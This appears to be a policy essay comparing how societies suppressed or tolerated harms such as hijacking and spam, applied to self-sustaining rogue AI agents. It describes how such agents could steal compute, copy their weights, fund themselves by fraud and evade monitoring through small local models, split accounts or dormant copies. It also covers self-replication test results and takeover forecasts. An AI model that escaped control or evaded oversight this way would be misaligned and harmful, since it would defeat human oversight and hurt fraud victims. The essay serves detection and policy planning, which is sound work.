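People seem able to fear a catastrophe without thinking it likely. Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked some of the students how many people foreign terrorists would kill in attacks on aircraft over the next 12 months. The median best estimate was 75.5 deaths. They also asked for a number that the death toll had only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching, and the median answer was 4,000.

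A government that planned for the students' worst case would therefore prepare for 53 times as many deaths as one that planned for their best estimate. If it also counted each death from terrorism double, as Robinson and colleagues thought might be right, the two adjustments together would give the threat about 100 times as much weight. This crude calculation goes much further towards explaining counterterrorism budgets than intent or dread does alone, but 100 is still well short of the factor of a thousand or more needed to justify the spending on Mueller and Stewart's figures.

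A frightening worst case does not guarantee that an effort will last. Public alarm over Conficker faded within weeks once the feared date passed quietly. Airport screening continued through the quiet years because it had become a routine that passengers paid for in their fares, so it did not depend on renewing the alarm every year.

People may also put a special value on eliminating a danger. The median student would have paid $20 more for a ticket to halve the risk of a terrorist attack on an aircraft, and $50 more to reduce it to zero. Eliminating the risk removes twice as much of it as halving it, so one would expect a price of about $40. The averages showed a larger premium, but the answers varied so widely that chance could explain it. If the preference is real, it would make voters reluctant to relax a measure that seems to have ended a harm, even if the measure costs a lot per incident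 prevented.

### Which factors matter most

Suppressing a deliberate harm seems to require two conditions: a choke point where controls can be imposed, and people subject to those controls who are unable or unwilling to block them. Hijacking after 1972 met both conditions, as did mass shootings in Britain and Australia. Driverless cars in California also meet them, at least while few people depend on the cars. Mass shootings in the United States don't meet the second condition because gun owners' representatives can block new laws. Drunk driving doesn't meet the first because it has no choke point that the police can use.

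Spam shows that the two conditions are not enough. Blocking spammers' payments would hardly have inconvenienced email users, but too few people cared enough to demand it. Somebody must also have a strong reason to act, and several of the other factors can provide one.

- A frightening worst case seems to be the most powerful of these, since it can move governments even when nobody has died.
- Visible deaths help most when many people die at once. Neither the size of the toll nor the ability to trace each death is a reliable guide.
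- A culpable actor helps if the authorities can reach that person or company. When they cannot, blame mostly produces anger.
- Concentrated losses help when stopping the harm is also the cheapest course for whoever bears them.

Apart from the simplest explanation, that societies suppress whatever kills the most people, which fails completely, private mitigation is the weakest general explanation. It probably helps keep spam and card fraud off the political agenda, but people also used private measures against hijackings and use them now against school shootings in the United States.

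### Why the ranking is uncertain

Seven factors that could each be present or absent would allow 128 combinations, but the table has 14 rows, and only two of them clearly show sustained suppression. With so few cases, another set of factors might fit just as well. Many of the rows also describe the United States, where it is unusually easy to block a law in Congress, so the comparison may exaggerate the importance of organised resistance.

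We chose these cases because they differ sharply. This makes patterns easier to see but probably also makes them look stronger than they are. A random sample would include many mundane harms, such as injuries from faulty ladders, that regulators have steadily reduced without tolerating or suppressing them in any dramatic way.

The factors also influence one another. Fear of a crash probably weakened the airlines' resistance to screening, and good filters made spam seem less harmful. Even the better-matched pairs differ in more than one way. Drunk driving has a more obvious culprit than speeding, and campaigners against it could also offer a remedy that left sober drivers alone.

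The most serious problem is hindsight. In the table, the airlines "gave way" in 1973, but an observer in October 1972 would have called their resistance strong and might have predicted that compliance would continue for years. Choke points are also easier to recognise once somebody has used them. In 1968, an FAA official mentioned searching every passenger while explaining why hijacking had no solution. In a fairer test, people who did not know the outcomes would rate each factor using only documents from the time.

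## Would self-sustaining AI agents be tolerated?

Nobody knows yet how societies will respond to self-sustaining AI agents, so hindsight cannot distort the ratings here as it may have done for hijacking. But the harm is difficult to rate because it has barely begun. Such an agent would need a trained model, computing power to run it, an income, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes three ways for an agent to get a model and a machine to run it on. It could steal the access keys that customers use to run a company's model, or break into a computer and run an open-weight model there. It could also copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a machine outside its developer's control. Criminals already steal computing power for profit by hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

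An agent could also pay its way. If it fitted on one graphics chip and rented that chip for $1.50 an hour, it would need about $13,000 a year:

24 × 365 × $1.50 = $13,140

Some people earn that much from freelance work online, and a fraudster can steal it from a single victim.

### How close they are

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to self-sustaining AI agents multiplying on a large scale once their models were capable enough. It estimated that the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the proceeds from one kind of email fraud.

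Models have since become much better at some of the necessary steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a test computer and installed a working copy of another model in 81 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts, and once spread through a chain of computers on three continents in under three hours.

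The test computers were easy targets with no defences, and the agents did not have to earn money or stay hidden. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote in *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) that they knew of no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control in the sense they studied. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their test environments, and that full escape was still hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

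Air and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI still researches it but no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release.

### Agents with an operator and agents without one

Criminals might run self-sustaining agents, or an agent might keep running without an operator. Police can arrest a criminal operator or freeze his money if he lives within their reach, and by Becker's theory, a greater chance of conviction should deter him. The authorities can't imprison an agent, so if it has no operator, they can act only against the machines and services it uses or the company that developed its model.

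It will often be hard to tell which kind of agent committed a crime. Victims of online fraud cannot see whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and police may search for an operator for months before concluding that there isn't one. Criminals may also lose control of their agents or abandon them, as Conficker's creators abandoned their worm. Crimes by the first self-sustaining agents will therefore probably appear in the statistics as ordinary cybercrime, which societies already tolerate.

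### Factors that favour toleration

The losses would be hard to notice at first. If 10,000 agents each stole the $13,140 they needed for a year, they would take about $131 million, or 0.6 percent of the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Reported losses rose by more than 30 times that amount between 2024 and 2025.

Some of the losses would be concentrated. A cloud company that found hundreds of agents using its machines for free would have good reason to remove them, but it would gain little by pursuing them onto a competitor's machines. Like the airlines before 1973, it might choose the cheapest remedy for itself and leave the larger problem unsolved.

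Agents that supported themselves through fraud would probably cause few deaths that anyone could trace to them. An agent that used ransomware against hospitals might kill people, but the evidence from American hospitals suggests that most of those deaths would be detectable only in statistical studies.

Private defence should also limit the damage. Sourbut puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and fixing flaws. However, companies pay to defend their own computers, and agents could move to machines that nobody defends. Conficker lasted longest on old, neglected computers for much the same reason. Good private defences could therefore reduce the pressure on governments without reducing the number of agents much.

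When an agent has no owner, the public also has no obvious person to blame. Blame contributed a great deal to the campaign against drunk driving, and it is hard to imagine a similar campaign against a program with no name, face or fixed location.

### Factors that favour suppression

Self-sustaining agents would score high on both dimensions that Slovic found in people's judgments of danger. They are new and hard to observe, and some prominent people in the field connect loss of control with the end of humanity. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports on a November lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Christiano told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

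Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Franzen is more worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

The American government acted after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown because it feared the worst case, even though no one was known to have died. But such fear can fade. The period that Amodei named ends between March and September 2027. If it passes quietly, public interest may drop as it did after Conficker's April 1 deadline, even though a quiet year would not refute a warning about what AI could do.

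Developers are much easier to reach than scammers abroad. California is suing OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' actions, and Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that calling agents "rogue" lets such companies avoid responsibility. His argument is convincing when a company started the agents on its own computers, but weaker when an agent uses an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded and some have altered. Alibaba, a Chinese company, released the Qwen models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues, and an American court would find it hard to hold Alibaba responsible for someone else's copy.

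Computing power looks like the best choke point. The most capable models run in large data centres, so an agent that uses one must send its requests to one of a few cloud companies. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to detect agents outside human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds communication networks and power supplies to the places where authorities could contain an AI system. Payment companies could also refuse to handle an agent's money, as banks did with some sellers who advertised through spam, although an agent might use cryptocurrency.

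An agent can avoid much of this control by using a small model. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip, and an agent on a hijacked machine does not have to send anything to a cloud company. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can detect less when an agent runs entirely on local hardware. An agent would therefore have to choose between a powerful model that others can watch and a weaker one that it can hide. This trade-off protects people only while open-weight models remain well behind the leading ones, and they are already only months behind.

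Resistance to controls would depend mostly on which controls a government chose. An identity check for people who rent powerful chips would be a minor inconvenience to lawful customers, as metal detectors were to airline passengers in 1973. A ban on open-weight models would burden businesses far more, and many of the largest technology companies have already campaigned against one. Controls would also become more burdensome if businesses let their own agents rent machines and make payments, because a check strict enough to stop every unauthorised agent would interrupt lawful ones too. Cloud companies might then accept some unauthorised agents for the same reason that shops accept some card fraud.

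### Achiam's forecast

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist earlier in 2026, thinks people will have to live with what he calls rogue AIs. *Demons in the Walls* (Welborn, 2026) reprints a post in which Achiam predicts that many will exist within a few years and will try to get money and power. He would not be very surprised if a few already existed, but he expects that any such agents are incompetent and will not last long without human help.

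Achiam thinks weaker models might be enough for self-sustaining agents, so he does not assume that such agents will escape from a leading company. In his view, a model close to today's best could plausibly pay for a rented server by doing freelance jobs. One agent might also combine models from several companies, using each through disposable accounts so that no single company could detect the whole arrangement. He therefore calls it wishful thinking to rely on containment or alignment alone. He argues that people avoid admitting this because it sounds defeatist, and that their reluctance hinders planning for how to detect and manage such agents.

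Yet he expects much less harm than most people do. He sees loss of control as a matter of degree and doubts that rogue AIs would have much power to coerce anyone. They would also have to compete for resources with AIs that served human interests better.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* disputes the point about coercion, arguing that rogue agents could threaten all of modern society by taking over the software that runs banks, power grids and air traffic control. That is a serious danger, but an agent that depended on rented machines would gain little if the banks or the grid collapsed. An agent that could survive without them, or that threatened to attack them to prevent its own removal, would be more dangerous.

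The commentator Glenn Reynolds, whose reaction Welborn also reprints, imagines agents that offer to pay people for resources. If that happened, some people would have good reason to hide the agents and oppose laws against them, whereas no group of citizens ever earned a living from hijacking.

Christiano is much more pessimistic than Achiam. He said in his lecture that the previous three to six months looked like what one might expect shortly before something really bad, and suggested that AI might try to take over within three years.

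*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, which predates Achiam's post, describes an exercise in Washington in which the players shut down AI systems around the world after an AI went conspicuously rogue. The shutdown took a few months in the game, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. This result depended heavily on their assumptions about such an AI's abilities, so it is weak evidence about the real world. But the exercise exposed a problem with relying on competition between AIs, because the shutdown also removed the systems that might have opposed the rogue one.

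Achiam is probably right that somebody will eventually fail to contain an agent, since so many people can run open-weight models. He has much weaker grounds for expecting the harm to be modest, because that requires defenders to stay ahead of the agents, including on computers whose owners do not pay for protection. Achiam himself doubts that the population of agents would be stable. He expects it to shift suddenly when conditions change, which he compares to matter changing phase.

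### Small losses that nobody can stop

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control and describes it on two scales. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard the event is to interrupt.

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
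- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This figure is the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

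The agents Achiam expects would not fit this scheme well, because they would do limited damage but would be very hard to get rid of. Stix and colleagues could rarely estimate persistence separately, so their graph uses the same dollar figure for both scales. It therefore cannot represent a harm like Conficker, which cost relatively little in its later years but continued for a decade. All 12 scenarios they plotted would cost at least $30 billion. Researchers who describe loss of control in concrete terms seem to have concentrated on disasters far larger than the one Achiam predicts.

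If each agent stole its running costs of $13,140 a year, it would take about 107,000 agents to cause $1.4 billion in losses in a year. People might not see even that as a national event. Victims of internet crime reported about 15 times as much to the FBI in 2025, and because the losses were spread across a great many separate crimes, the total led to no emergency measures. If agents spread their thefts in the same way, they could pass the threshold for bounded loss of control while the public still thought the thefts were just fraud.

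### A population that can grow

Most tolerated harms are bearable partly because they will probably be about as bad next year as they are now. Road deaths and spam usually change slowly. Fraud has grown faster, but to grow, the largest scam operations have to recruit, house and guard more workers. Self-sustaining agents could copy themselves and might also improve, so harm that people found bearable one year might be much greater the next.

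A simple model illustrates the difference. None of the numbers in it is an estimate.

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cN

Here N is the number of agents and r is the weekly rate at which they would multiply if they had plenty of resources. Defenders remove a share c of the agents each week, and K is the number that the available computing power and income could support. The population settles at the level where new agents exactly replace the ones that defenders remove:

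K(1 − c/r)

If the agents' growth rate is 10 percent a week and defenders remove 6 percent a week, the population settles at 40 percent of K. If the agents improve and their growth rate rises to 20 percent while removal stays the same, it settles at 70 percent. Defenders would have to double their removal rate to 12 percent to bring it back to 40 percent. If they remove agents at least as fast as the agents can multiply, the population dies out.

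Conficker's growth rate was close to zero by the time infections began to fall. Infections then fell by about 0.9 percent a week in the median country. In this model, a worm that could add even 1 percent a week to its infections by finding new flaws would not have died out.

The growth rate also determines how long a society has to decide whether to tolerate the agents. Suppose K is 1 million and the population starts with 100 agents. With 6 percent removal and 10 percent growth, the population takes about four years to reach half its final size. With 20 percent growth, it takes a little more than a year.

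Suppression could be less work than toleration once it succeeded. At 10 percent growth and 6 percent removal, defenders would have to remove 24,000 agents a week indefinitely. If they raised the removal rate to 9.9 percent, only 10,000 agents would remain, and defenders would remove 990 a week. But the remaining agents would probably be the best hidden, so each would cost more to find. Voters might also ask why they were paying so much to control something so rare.

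### A threshold for takeoff

In the simple model, a few surviving agents can rebuild the whole population if they multiply faster than defenders remove them. Crawley and Tanaka get a different result for agents that cooperate. Their model, published in October 2026, treats the agents as making joint attempts to gain more machines. A larger group is more likely to succeed because its members can divide the work and share what they discover. The population grows when

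κ·p(N) > μ

where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the average number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost during each attempt. A small group fails too often to replace its losses and dies out. A large group can grow without limit, even if its individual members are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped to show that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

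The threshold is

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a test group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much a group gains from being larger. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to replace its losses. The threshold is about 463 agents when β is 0.035. A laboratory that tested only the group of 16 would see it shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model could not spread.

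Small changes to these numbers can change the threshold a lot. If defenders removed agents a quarter faster, so that the group had to succeed 25 percent of the time, the formula would give a threshold of about 2,900. Halving β in the original example would raise it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, so the model cannot yet show how large a population would be dangerous.

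Its assumptions also favour growth. The agents never run short of computers to take over, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. In reality, a large population might attract enough attention to stop its growth. Crawley and Tanaka say they do not know whether any existing population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. They want developers to enlarge groups gradually in controlled tests and measure how the groups' abilities change.

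If such a threshold exists, suppression would be easier than the simple model implies. A large shutdown could push the population below the threshold, and the remaining copies would die out without anyone having to find them all. If there is no threshold, survivors matter much more. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system may leave dormant copies on many devices and restart them once the authorities relax controls.

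### Three outcomes

The number of agents might stay low enough for people to tolerate indefinitely. Companies would remove agents from their own machines, banks would refund some of the victims, and organisations like Shadowserver would warn the owners of hijacked computers. For this to last, defenders would have to remove agents faster whenever agents learned to multiply faster. That is possible, because defenders can use AI too and will often have access to better models.

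Governments might instead suppress the agents while they are still few. They could require identity checks for renting powerful chips, make cloud companies look for agents with no owner, and hold developers liable for escapes. This case partly meets the two conditions that hijacking met after 1972: the most capable agents have a choke point, and the controls would seriously inconvenience few lawful customers.

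There is not yet a strong enough reason to act. The break-in at Hugging Face has not provided one so far, and a few agents living on small frauds probably would not either, though a more frightening incident might. Britain's experience with bank transfer fraud suggests that making companies pay could also provide one. If a cloud company had to cover part of the damage done from its machines, it would have reason to search for unauthorised agents before a disaster happened.

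The worst outcome would be for societies to tolerate the agents until suppressing them had become too damaging. Losses would stay small for years while the agents became more capable and moved to machines that were harder to find. Gruetzemacher describes how the response to a hostile AI might then have to escalate. Authorities would first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and cut off computing power, and in an extreme case switch off power supplies. He accepts that this last step could cause catastrophic damage, and would use it only to prevent something worse. A government facing that choice might well decide to live with the agents.

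Hijacking, spam and the other cases did not become harder to stop simply by continuing. Invasive species are a closer comparison, because people can often clear a new species from a single pond but can rarely remove one that has spread across a continent.

Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power for a shutdown. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, and suppression would remain possible for longer. These supplies would also help in other emergencies, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that AI agents will ever be a serious threat.

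Governments seem more likely to tolerate self-sustaining AI agents than to suppress them at first, because early losses would resemble those from a crime they already live with. It is much less clear whether that toleration would last, because that depends on how fast agents can multiply and how fast defenders can remove them. No one has good measurements of either.

### Telling the outcomes apart

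| Sign | Lasting toleration | Early suppression | Toleration until suppression is too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the next confirmed case | Companies remove the agent under existing rules | An inquiry leads to new controls | Companies remove the agent under existing rules |
| How long agents survive | About as long as before, or less | Less and less | Longer and longer |
| Where agents run | Rented or neglected machines | Few places | More and more on hidden machines |
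| Checks on renting powerful chips | Loose | Strict, even in quiet years | Loose, or strict only after agents no longer need to rent |
| Losses | A small, steady share of cybercrime | Close to zero | Small at first, then rising quickly |

In the early years, losses and official responses would look much the same whether toleration was going to last or fail. How long agents survived would be more informative. If they survived longer each year even though defenders searched just as hard, the defenders would be falling behind. The number of agents found would be harder to interpret, since either more agents or better detection could raise it.

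Collecting this evidence would take an organised effort that does not yet exist. Bollinger and colleagues identified 12 kinds of trace that agents outside human control might leave, including unusual traffic to cloud companies and signs of copying from one machine to another. They judged that outsiders could rarely detect the copying unless regulators gave them access to companies' data. They found that no single institution has all the network, financial and other records it would need. They propose an international monitoring body that does not depend on money from AI companies.

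Without such monitoring, governments might have to wait until losses became obvious, which could leave them little time to act. In the simple model with 20 percent growth and 6 percent removal, the population grows from 100 agents to 10,000 in about 33 weeks. Those 10,000 agents would still cause less than 1 percent of the losses reported to the FBI, but the population would reach 350,000 only about 30 weeks later.
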